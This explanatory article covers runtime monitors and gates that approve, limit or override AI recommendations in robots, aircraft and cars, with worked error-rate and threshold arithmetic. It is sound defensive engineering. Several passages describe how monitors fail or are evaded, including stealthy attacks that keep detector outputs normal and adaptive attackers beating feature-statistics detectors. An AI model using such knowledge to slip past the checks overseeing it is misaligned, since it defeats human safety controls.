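# Runtime attack detection and risk estimation as a gate on AI recommendations in critical systems

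## What a runtime gate does and how its errors are counted

A runtime gate is a mechanism between an AI system and the equipment the AI helps control. It approves, limits, replaces or escalates each action the AI proposes, before the action takes effect. Engineers use gates where a wrong action can injure people or wreck equipment, as in cars, aircraft, insulin pumps and electricity grids. The proposed action is a recommendation whether a machine carries it out directly or a human operator reads and accepts it.

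Gates exist because nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will behave correctly. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), formal methods can certify a network only against narrow classes of manipulation and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing. Testing always leaves some errors undiscovered. When the AI is wrong or someone has tampered with it, a gate is meant to keep the resulting action from doing harm.

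### One recommendation from sensor to motor

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a gate on a small four-wheeled rover that drives itself along a laboratory corridor. A laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the surroundings ten times a second, and software reduces each scan to three distances: straight ahead, 45 degrees to the left and 45 degrees to the right. A neural network uses these distances to recommend a forward speed and a turning rate.

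A second program, the monitor, watches the rover while it runs and reports signs of danger. It compares the three distances with three nested zones around the vehicle. If no wall or obstacle lies inside any zone, the network's command goes to the motors unchanged. An object in the outermost zone limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second, and an object in the middle zone limits it to 1 metre per second. If an object enters the innermost zone, the rover stops, and the network regains control only after a human operator acknowledges the stop. The mechanism therefore combines approval, limitation, a fallback (the simpler behaviour that replaces an overridden recommendation) and escalation to a person.

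The zone number serves here as a risk score, a number that summarises current danger, but it is not a probability. The edge of each zone is a threshold, the value at which the gate acts. Nesti and colleagues set these edges by experiment because the rover slides on the smooth floor before it stops. They kept the side zones small because the corridor is only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have stopped the rover repeatedly for no good reason.

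Nesti and colleagues ran their tests on the physical rover. When they drove it towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, the zones left enough room to brake. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command followed within one 100-millisecond cycle. To simulate an attack, they used an internet connection to double the network's speed output. The rover began to weave and came closer to the walls, which triggered the speed limits, and it reached the end of the course without an emergency stop. They concede that this might not count as a proper cyber-attack. Still, the gate worked without recognising an attack, because its monitor only had to detect that the walls were near. An attack detector, by contrast, is a monitor built to recognise deliberate manipulation of data, software or commands.

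### The Simplex architecture

The rover uses the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. A high-performance controller runs the system but isn't guaranteed to keep it safe. A simple safe controller can always bring the system back to a safe condition, and a monitor switches between the two.

The design is older than modern AI and came from the problem of safely upgrading industrial control software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described factories that kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. The standard protection was to run copies of the same program on several computers and follow the majority. This leads to what they called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the others outvote them, but if they upgrade the majority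 and the new program has a bug, the whole system fails.

They stopped comparing outputs and looked at the plant instead. They divided its possible states into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs) and hazardous states, which lie between. A new controller may issue commands very different from the old ones, provided that the plant stays within its safety constraints. If the plant leaves them, a trusted controller takes over. At demonstrations, the team invited the audience to rewrite the software balancing an inverted pendulum, even with bugs, and reported that performance could improve but not degrade. A version with three computers also withstood malicious commands from someone with full administrator rights on one of them, so the design offered some protection from the start against attackers who controlled only one machine. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998),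 in *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, without adding or deleting items, and then check whether the result is in order, which takes little time. If the check fails or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

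Control is harder to check than sorting, because often no quick test can establish that a steering or throttle command is the right one. Sha therefore uses a weaker test, which checks whether the safe controller could still recover the system after the command is carried out. His method rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts any other without proof that it is right. He gives the Boeing 777 as an example from real operation. Its sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft inside the region that a second, simpler controller can handle. The simpler controller is based on control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which have more than 25 years of use.

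Nesti and colleagues worked out such a region for a real inverted pendulum. Four numbers describe the pendulum's state *x*: two angles and the speeds at which they change. From the equations of motion they computed a matrix *P* such that the safe controller should be able to recover from any state in which

*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1.

The left-hand side works as an instability index. It is zero when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and approaches 1 as the state nears the limit of what the safe controller can recover from. When the index passes 1, the monitor switches control from the neural network to the safe controller. It switches back only when the index has dropped below 0.1, because a single threshold could make the two controllers alternate rapidly, which can itself destabilise the system.

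Nesti and colleagues point out a gap in the guarantee. One bad command could move the pendulum from inside the region to an unrecoverable state before the monitor's next check. A strict design would predict the next state and test that too. They left this out because computing time was limited and the estimated region was conservative, and the problem never arose in their experiments. They also varied the model's parameters by 5% and sampled the region's boundary for states wrongly classed as recoverable. They found none, though sampling cannot rule them out.

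Using Simplex with deep learning is also difficult because the network usually needs a large operating system, many software libraries and sometimes an internet connection, all of which an intruder could exploit. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran the network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one computer, kept apart by a small supervising program called a hypervisor. On the rover, the virtual machine that holds the monitor and drives the motors has no internet access. On the pendulum, the monitor also checks that the network's answers arrive on time. Sha wanted engineers to verify in any such design that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs within its deadline, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed possible. The measures Nesti and colleagues took correspond to the first two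 of these properties.

### Letting the monitor use the AI's outputs

A simple monitor tends to intervene unnecessarily. Perception Simplex, a version of the design for self-driving cars, uses LiDAR and a geometric algorithm to find obstacles that the car's neural network has missed. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect any obstacle whose height *y* and distance *x* satisfy *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee determines a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the algorithm has no information about lanes, and its only override is a full stop, so the car may stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

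Safety standards forbid the obvious remedy of giving the monitor the lane markings that the neural network has found, because a monitor that relies on the AI may inherit its mistakes. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) worked out when an exception is sound. They drew the driving software as a graph whose arrows show the dependences through which faults can spread, and examined how a given AI function relates to obstacle detection, the function being supervised.

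- If obstacle detection depends on the function, as it does on an early image-processing stage, the monitor must not use it. A single fault there could blind the detector and its monitor together.
- If the function depends on obstacle detection, using it would create a loop that their proof does not cover, so they exclude it as well.
- If neither depends on the other, the monitor may use it. Lane detection falls into this class, and the guarantee against a failure of obstacle detection alone survives.

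Synergistic Simplex carries more risk than Perception Simplex when both functions fail together. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault causes a system failure directly, *f*₂ the probability that an obstacle-detection fault does so when nothing stops it, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane-detection fault misleads the monitor. The probability of system failure when both functions are faulty is then *f*₁ under Perception Simplex, *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ under Synergistic Simplex, and *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ with no monitor. With made-up values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 for *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, these are 20%, 40% and 60%. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on *f*₃, which they did not measure.

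When the monitor rejects a proposal, it first sends the violated constraint, such as the position of a missed obstacle, back to the AI's planner and requests a new proposal. The gate adopts the new proposal if it passes the check and otherwise applies the fallback.

All the evidence for Synergistic Simplex comes from simulation. In the CARLA driving simulator, the unprotected network crashed in every run with an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, while both Simplex versions stopped every time. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, no version crashed, but Perception Simplex finished the route in only 1 of 10 runs. When the monitor received the lane information, it eased off the throttle instead of braking hard, and the car finished 7 of 10. The team tested the request for a new proposal separately in the nuPlan simulator, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. No experiment combined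 the two links in one vehicle.

The proof and the tests also assume stationary obstacles and working sensors, and the tests assume correct lane detection. The assumption about sensors matters most for protection against attack, because the guarantee does not cover corrupted sensor signals. Lane and obstacle detection may be independent in the graph but still use the same camera and LiDAR, so an attacker who corrupts those signals could defeat both at once.

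### Attack, fault and unfamiliar input

An attack, a fault or an unfamiliar input can make a recommendation dangerous. In an attack, someone deliberately manipulates data, software or commands. In a fault, a component breaks or malfunctions without anyone intending it. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input is unlike the data the model was trained on, and it can occur even when every part works as designed and nobody is interfering.

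A car may miss a stop sign for any of three reasons. Someone may have put stickers on the sign, and researchers have shown that stickers can fool vision systems in the real world. The camera may have failed. Or the sign may stand in heavy snow when the training pictures showed clear days. In all three cases the car drives on, and the gate has perhaps a tenth of a second to react. That is often too little time to diagnose the cause, but the gate can usefully check whether the proposed speed is safe given what lies ahead.

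Diagnosis is also unreliable. The National Academies explain that no detector of unfamiliar inputs can be perfect, because a network learns only the features its training task required. A new kind of object that differs from known ones only in other features looks familiar to it. Detectors for neural networks work in several ways, such as by measuring the network's uncertainty, but this limit applies to any detector that relies on the features the network has learned.

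Bansal and colleagues used the same idea in their experiments. They recorded the AI's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the car behaved as it would if sensor noise, an attack or a gap in the training data had made it miss the obstacle. This is a fair test of the override, but it doesn't show how often each cause would occur or whether an attacker could mislead the monitor too.

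Once the gate has intervened, the cause of the problem determines whether the fallback will work. The rover's safe controller is a good defence against a corrupted neural network, but it reads the same LiDAR as the network, so it may be no defence if the LiDAR is corrupted. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can also change how a machine responds to commands, so a safe controller designed for the intact machine may no longer be safe.

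An attack also differs statistically from a broken sensor or a snowstorm because an attacker chooses when it happens. The attacker may design a stealthy attack, which keeps the detector's output within its normal range. A detection rate measured on random faults is therefore a poor estimate of the detection rate for attacks.

### False alarms, missed attacks and delay

A false alarm is an alarm raised when there is no attack or hazard. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless checks that raise an alarm. A missed attack is one that raises no alarm in time to prevent harm, and the detection rate is the share of attacked checks that raise an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. A false-alarm rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of alarms are real, though readers often take it that way.

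Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm. It belongs in the definition of a missed attack because a late alarm may be useless. At top speed, the rover covers 30 centimetres in one 100-millisecond cycle, before the brakes begin to act. Sha and colleagues bounded part of the delay in their three-computer system, where the faulty computer loses control within twice the longest sampling period once a violation is detectable. If an attack stays undetectable for an hour, that hour also counts towards the delay, but the bound does not cover it.

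These measures describe alarms, so the gate's decisions need two separate terms. An unsafe approval is the acceptance of an action that would break a safety limit, and a false rejection is the refusal of an action that would have been safe. The counts of alarm errors and decision errors can differ. In the rover experiment, the gate missed the attack completely but made no unsafe approval that led to a collision. Perception Simplex made false rejections when it stopped for obstacles in the next lane, even though the obstacles were real.

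### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a monitor checks a system for attacks every five minutes. That makes 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 checks a year. Suppose further that an attack is under way during 10 of them, that the detector catches 95% of attacked checks, and that it has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The expected counts for the year are these:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
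| Attacked checks | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Normal checks | 1,051.1 | 104,058.9 | 105,110 |
| All checks | 1,060.6 | 104,059.4 | 105,120 |

Of about 1,061 alarms, 9.5 are real, so the precision is 0.9%. Operators would see nearly three false alarms a day and one real alarm every five or six weeks.

The detector is not faulty, but normal checks outnumber attacked ones by more than 10,000 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate limits a detector's performance more than its ability to catch intruders does. In this example, a perfect detection rate would raise precision only from 0.90% to 0.94%. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm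 rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

One remedy is to wait for a second alarm. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur only about 10 times a year. But they may well cluster, since a drifting sensor that triggers one alarm is likely to trigger the next. Waiting also delays detection by another five minutes, which may be tolerable for a reservoir but is far too long for a car.

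False alarms waste effort, and frequent ones can also lead people to ignore a detector or switch it off, as a University of Texas lecture, *Intrusion Detection*, warns. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer networks, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

### Where to set the threshold

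Whether a gate should act depends on the consequences of acting or not acting, as well as on its precision. An alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 may still deserve a response if responding causes little disruption and ignoring the one correct alarm would be catastrophic. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss, using the probability of each possibility in the case at hand.

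Let *p* be the probability that the system is under attack, given all the evidence so far. Let *c* be the cost of a needless override, such as lost production or a sudden stop, and *L* the loss that a justified override avoids. Overriding wastes *c* with probability 1 − *p*, an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. Approving the recommendation forgoes the saving *L* with probability *p*, an expected cost of *pL*. Overriding is the better choice when

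(1 − *p*)*c* < *pL*, that is, when *p* > *c*/(*c* + *L*).

With *c* = 1 and *L* = 99, the threshold is 1/100. The gate should override whenever the probability of attack exceeds 1%, even though most overrides near that threshold will be unnecessary.

Under this rule, a gate using the detector above should not override after a single alarm, because the probability of attack is then 0.9%, just under the threshold. Over a year, overriding on every alarm would lose about 1,051 units through needless interventions and save about 941 (9.5 × 99). If the avoidable loss were 200, the threshold would drop to 0.5% and the same alarms would justify an override.

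A gate can do better if it can also limit an action. Suppose a needless speed limit loses 0.1 units and a justified one prevents a loss of 50. By the same reasoning, the gate should approve the action when the probability of an attack is below about 0.2%, limit it between 0.2% and 1.8%, and switch to the fallback above that. A single alarm, at 0.9%, falls in the middle band. Limiting the action on every alarm would lose about 105 units a year and prevent losses of 475. The National Academies recommend much the same for a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which is safer and gives the system a better view.

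The rule holds only if *p* is a calibrated probability, meaning that events given a 1% probability happen 1% of the time. Many risk scores are not calibrated, and attack detectors are especially prone to losing calibration. Suppose that engineers tune the detector above on test data in which half of the cases are attacks, a common way to get enough examples. In those data 99% of alarms are real, so the tuned detector reports a 99% probability of attack. In operation, only 0.9% of alarms are real. A gate that put the reported number into the cost rule would override on every alarm. The National Academies note that calibration needs comparatively little data, but that the data must resemble what the system will encounter after deployment. Such data hardly exist for attacks, and an attacker can change tactics once a calibration is known.

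The rule also depends on the fallback being safe. *L* is the loss that the override avoids, so it is smaller if the fallback often fails under attack. If *L* falls from 99 to 19, the threshold rises from 1% to 5%. A fallback that is hazardous in normal conditions, such as an abrupt stop in fast traffic, raises *c* and therefore also raises the threshold. If the attack has corrupted the sensor on which the fallback depends, overriding may do more harm than approving, in which case *L* is negative and no probability of attack justifies the override.

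## Monitoring a neural network that finds the runway

The rover's monitor could compare every command with the distance to the nearest wall. A network that interprets camera images is harder to supervise, because there is often no simple measurement to check its output against. For example, a network on a landing aircraft may draw a rectangle labeled "runway" in the wrong place on the camera image. The gate cannot look up the correct position, because the aircraft relies on the network to find it.

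In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for vision-based landing, in which software computes the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) estimate that an error of more than two pixels in a similar system can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres.

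Dario and colleagues trained a small version of the object detector YOLOv5 on 6,410 images of 22 runways. Both the training and test images are synthetic (the training set comes from Google Earth Studio), so none of the results come from a real flight. Researchers can mark each answer right or wrong in a test because they know where the runway is, but a monitor in flight has to rely on indirect signs.

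### Three kinds of monitor

An operating-condition monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed the system for. For the runway detector, these conditions include clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a cone-shaped approach region. The monitor built by Dario and colleagues tests only the last of these because the dataset has no weather records. It accepts an image if the aircraft is 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away along the approach, on a path that slopes down at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side. It also checks that roll, pitch and yaw are within limits.

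These thresholds come from the specification, so engineers can verify the rules without knowing anything about the network. But because the rules don't cover the image or the network, the monitor misses problems with either. It would not detect a dirty lens, for example, because that does not change the aircraft's position. The monitor also needs that position from another source, such as GPS, and a false GPS signal could make its results wrong.

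An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges in each training image. They fitted a statistical distribution to each property and set thresholds to exclude its extremes, for instance the most extreme 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four properties falls outside its range.

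If each range excludes 1% of the training images, the monitor should reject at most 4% of similar images, but it rejected 19% of the ordinary test images. These showed 79 new runways, some of them from outside the approach region, and either difference may have been enough to trigger the monitor. It can miss unusual content in an image with ordinary statistics. For example, a straight road beside an airport might have the same brightness and edges as a runway.

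An out-of-model-scope monitor, or model-scope monitor, examines a network's output or the internal values, called features, from which the network computes that output. Dario and colleagues collected the features in the network's last layer before the output for every correct detection in the training set. They sorted these features into groups and enclosed each group in a box, defined by a lowest and a highest value for every feature. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose features fall outside the boxes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version of this method, which uses the smallest boxes that contain all the training features. The edge of the box is the threshold, so the most extreme training examples determine it.

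This monitor misses incorrect detections whose features resemble those of correct ones. It may also miss a runway that the network has overlooked completely, because it examines the features of detections and the network may not have produced any.

Some other model-scope monitors reject the network's low-confidence answers, but Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that networks can be wrong with high confidence. Others run the network several times with small random changes and measure how far the answers differ, which takes computing time that an aircraft or car may not have. Still others look for inconsistency over time, such as an object that keeps appearing and disappearing between video frames.

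### Distance from the training data

A box treats each feature separately, so it misses combinations of values that are individually normal but never occur together. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for such combinations. Lee and colleagues applied it to neural network features in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Dario and colleagues class it with the model-scope monitors but did not test it on runways.

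Let *f*(*x*) be the list of features that the network computes for an image *x*. Let *μ* be the average of these lists over the training images, and let Σ be their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

*D*²(*x*) = (*f*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*).

Take a network with just two features, whose averages are 4 and 6. Both have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so when one is high the other usually is too. If *a* and *b* are the amounts by which a new image's features differ from the averages, the formula becomes

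*D*² = (*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²) / 0.36.

An image with features (5, 7) has both features one unit above average, so *D*² = 0.4/0.36 ≈ 1.1. An image with features (5, 5) has one feature a unit above average and the other a unit below, so *D*² = 3.6/0.36 = 10. Both images are the same ordinary distance from the average, and a box drawn around a large training set would probably contain both. The Mahalanobis distance is larger for the second image because its features break the usual pattern.

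The threshold depends on how many false alarms the engineers will accept. If the two features follow a normal distribution, the fraction of ordinary images with a squared distance above *t* is *e*^(−*t*/2). A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore requires a threshold of *t* ≈ 9.2, at which the monitor would accept (5, 7) and reject (5, 5).

Real networks have hundreds of features, which complicates the calculation. When a network distinguishes several classes of object, the method computes an average for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one. All classes share one covariance matrix because, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains, there are usually too few examples to estimate a matrix for each. Even the shared matrix often has no inverse, and *Igeood* (2022) describes the usual substitute, a pseudo-inverse. The full method also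 computes a weighted sum of distances from several layers of the network. It learns the weights from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar examples, so engineers need some unfamiliar examples in advance, and the weights may work less well for other kinds of unfamiliar examples.

A large distance means that the network's features are unusual, but distance alone does not show whether its answer is right.

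### What the monitors caught and what they discarded

Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on 2,212 images, each showing one runway. They judged the network right if it found the runway and reported nothing else. The runway counted as found if the overlap between its true rectangle and the network's was at least 70% of the total area the two rectangles covered. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

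Three measures describe the monitor's performance, each as a share of all images. The safety gain is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor rejected the result. The residual hazard is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor accepted the result. The availability cost is the share on which the network was right and the monitor rejected the result. The first three columns of figures in the table give these measures. The last column, calculated from them, gives the share of accepted results that were wrong.

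| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating-condition | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating-condition and out-of-distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Operating-condition and model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
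| Out-of-distribution and model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the network's errors. Their combined gain was about three quarters of the sum of their separate gains, 12.7%, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement one another. But the monitors also discarded 39% of the network's correct results, or 31.1% of all images.

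The last column is less encouraging. With all three monitors, 17.7% of the accepted results were still wrong, compared with 20.2% with no monitoring. The monitors caught wrong results on 9.7% of all images, while discarding the same number of images at random would have caught 8.2%. Most of the difference comes from the model-scope monitor. The network had been wrong on 38% of the images this monitor rejected, compared with 22% for the operating-condition monitor and 21% for the out-of-distribution monitor, which are barely above the 20% among all images. Adding the out-of-distribution monitor to the other two raised the availability cost by more than ten percentage points without making the accepted results more reliable.

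One defense of the operating-condition monitor is that engineers have made no claim about the network's performance outside the approach region, so a correct answer there is partly luck. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the monitors discard too much for use in a safety-critical system.

The out-of-distribution monitor did much better on test images damaged with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three levels of severity. The operating-condition monitor could not detect this damage, because the recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same.

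Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image and so caught every error, while the model-scope monitor caught fewer than 6%. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied so closely to the network is affected by the same disturbances. They recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and leaving the finer decisions to the model-scope monitor.

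Under the lightest noise, however, the network was still right on 68.1% of the images, and the out-of-distribution monitor discarded nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues accept this because such damage is rare. In the heaviest fog, the monitor caught nearly all the errors but also discarded 94% of the correct results. These rejections were proper because fog is outside the specified operating conditions. The monitor was in effect making up for the missing weather records.

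Frosted blur of medium severity raised the network's error rate to 38.6% but hardly affected the four image properties. The two monitors together missed 71% of these errors.

### Why an unusual image is not a wrong answer

Guérin and colleagues had already argued that much research on monitors measures the wrong thing. Researchers commonly test a monitor by mixing ordinary images with unusual ones and counting how many of the unusual ones it finds. A gate needs to find the images that the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues define a network's scope as the set of inputs for which its answer is correct:

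*D*_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}.

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's answer, not its features, and Ω(*x*) is the true answer. An ideal monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. The set is specific to one network, so a second network trained on the same data may need a different monitor.

Their example is a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. It is right on 93.7% of the original test photographs. Brightening them step by step lowers its accuracy to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the photographs become unusual. If a monitor rejects everything from the first step on, four out of five of the answers it discards at that step are correct. If it accepts all the original photographs, it lets through the 6.3% that the network gets wrong.

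Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including the box method and the Mahalanobis distance, on two network designs and 27 sets of unusual images. They found that very good results at spotting unusual images can give a false impression of safety, and that tests on unusual images do not identify the monitor that is best at catching errors. Monitors also worked better when the network's mistakes were left out of the monitor's training data. Dario and colleagues followed this advice when they built their boxes.

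The runway results fit this argument, because the out-of-distribution monitor was good at detecting damaged images but poor at detecting errors on undamaged ones. So its usefulness depends on how often damaged images occur in service, which a test set cannot show.

Valentin and colleagues tried to examine more directly how the network finds the runway. They trained a different kind of network, a vision transformer, to locate four points on the runway, and broke its internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. The training images came from two simulators and two satellite sources. They classed a pattern as content, such as a runway edge, if it behaved the same way across all four sources, and otherwise as style, such as haze or colour. Their monitor checks 34 of the patterns, 78% of them content, and rejects the result if the network has not found enough of what makes up a runway.

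On an artificial test set, this monitor scored 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given a random acceptable image and a random unacceptable one, the monitor ranks them correctly 96% of the time. The score does not depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show how many good detections the monitor would discard in use. If unacceptable images are rare, most of its alarms could be false.

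Terms vary between research groups. Valentin and colleagues use "out of model scope" to mean that the network has failed to find the features it needs, a narrower category than wrong answers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses "out-of-distribution" for nearly all the problems in this section. Its example is a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operating conditions. A rare European sign is within them but may appear in too few training images. A third sign may be well represented in the training images, yet the network has not learned it because the engineers chose settings that gave the best average score. These cases correspond roughly to the three kinds of runway monitor.

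### What the surveys find missing

Ferreira and colleagues divide the design of a monitor into five stages: identifying the threats, deriving requirements, detecting failures, reacting to them and evaluating the result. They observe that most research covers only detection. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) divides detection methods by whether they examine the network's inputs, internal values or outputs.

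Threats include objects of a kind the network has never learned, familiar objects that look different from its training examples, damaged images, deliberate manipulation and mistakes on ordinary images. Each may need a different response. For example, software can remove some noise from an image, but this won't help the network recognise an object it has no category for.

Requirements are easy to write for a simple sensor such as the rover's laser scanner, where a distance limit is enough. Nobody can write a similar rule for the pixels of a camera image, so engineers usually settle for "detect when the network is wrong". This requirement treats all errors alike. In the runway study, a rectangle with 69% overlap and one on the wrong side of the airport both count as errors. Ferreira and colleagues want designers to work out which errors are dangerous in which situations. They cite research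 on a self-driving car in which a missed obstacle was a threat only at certain speeds and distances.

Published results on detection reportedly conflict. An earlier benchmark by Ferreira and others found several methods unsatisfactory, despite good results in the original papers. Most detectors of unusual inputs produced many false alarms and missed many of the network's errors, and the runway data show the same pattern.

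Monitors are usually tested on stored images, and in their survey Ferreira and colleagues cite evidence that this overstates how well they work. Simulations of a complete vehicle revealed safety violations that tests on stored images had missed. They also describe a more promising simulation, in which four monitors checked a network that steered an aircraft along the ground, and kept the aircraft on the runway every time the network would have steered it off. Ferreira and colleagues call for shared benchmarks, better ways of combining monitors and methods that run on the limited computers inside vehicles.

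Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 academic and industry publications on machine learning systems, not just safety-critical ones. They found that researchers often overlook the difficulties of the people who run these systems, and that there are few automated monitoring tools that users can adapt to their needs.

### Switching to perception without AI

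The runway study does not test what the aircraft should do after the monitor rejects an image. Simplex hands control to a simpler controller, but that controller still needs the position of the runway or obstacle. According to Ferreira and colleagues, engineers have no way to get this kind of information without machine learning for many vision tasks. The usual responses in a car are therefore to brake hard, which can be dangerous on a motorway, or to hand over to a human driver, who may not react in time.

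*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib et al., 2026) proposes a fallback for self-driving cars that replaces the perception system as well. Normally, several neural networks identify the objects around the car. The fallback instead groups LiDAR points into clusters and classifies them by fixed geometric rules, so a box-shaped cluster counts as a vehicle and a cylindrical one as a pedestrian. It recognises fewer things than the networks, but it needs no training data and cannot fail merely because a scene is new. The car can then continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

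One monitor in this design compares the networks' outputs, but only within a zone around the car whose size depends on its speed and steering. Without that limit, harmless disagreements about distant objects would keep setting off alarms. If one network disagrees with the majority, the system excludes it. Another monitor switches the car to the geometric fallback when it detects a scene unlike the training data.

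Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network detected a truck, the LiDAR network detected no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. With only two networks there is no majority, so the monitor could detect that one was wrong but could not identify which one.

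In another test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The training data contained no pedestrians in this position, and the monitor raised an alarm and stopped the car. After the team retrained the network with the recorded scene, the network recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. This shows that the network can learn a scene it is trained on, but it is little evidence that the network would recognise a person lying somewhere else. And since the monitor no longer stops the car in this scene, the car is safe only if the rest of the driving software stops it for the person.

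These tests used a real car, but Aslam and colleagues give no false-alarm or detection rates. They also state that they have not yet validated the automatic switch to the geometric fallback, so the tests demonstrate only the emergency stop. If the switch works, it should help against a manipulated camera image, but less against corrupted LiDAR data, which the fallback and one of the networks both use.

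### Images altered to deceive the network

An attacker can alter an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. Dario and colleagues classify such cases as errors on ordinary-looking data and leave them to the model-scope monitor. They tested only random damage, and those results don't reliably predict what happens under attack.

Many researchers have built detectors for altered inputs. Lee and colleagues proposed using the Mahalanobis distance to detect both altered inputs and unfamiliar images, and *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) applies it to recordings of brain activity. Such detectors have difficulty with adaptive attackers, who know the defence and plan against it. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that Carlini and Wagner examined several detectors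 based on the statistics of a network's features or on its uncertainty, and found that attackers could evade them relatively easily. The title of *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* indicates that later work found strong detectors of unfamiliar inputs vulnerable too. Ferreira and colleagues also expect altered inputs to fool general-purpose monitors and recommend dedicated ones.

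Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tests of image classifiers and is several years old, so it does not settle how well a current runway monitor would perform. But it does mean that a detection rate measured against attackers who ignore the detector cannot be relied on to predict how well the detector would perform against an attacker who has studied it. A gate that uses such a detector could estimate the probability of attack as near zero during a well-planned attack, and would then approve the recommendation.

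## Estimating collision risk from monitor alarms in a self-driving car

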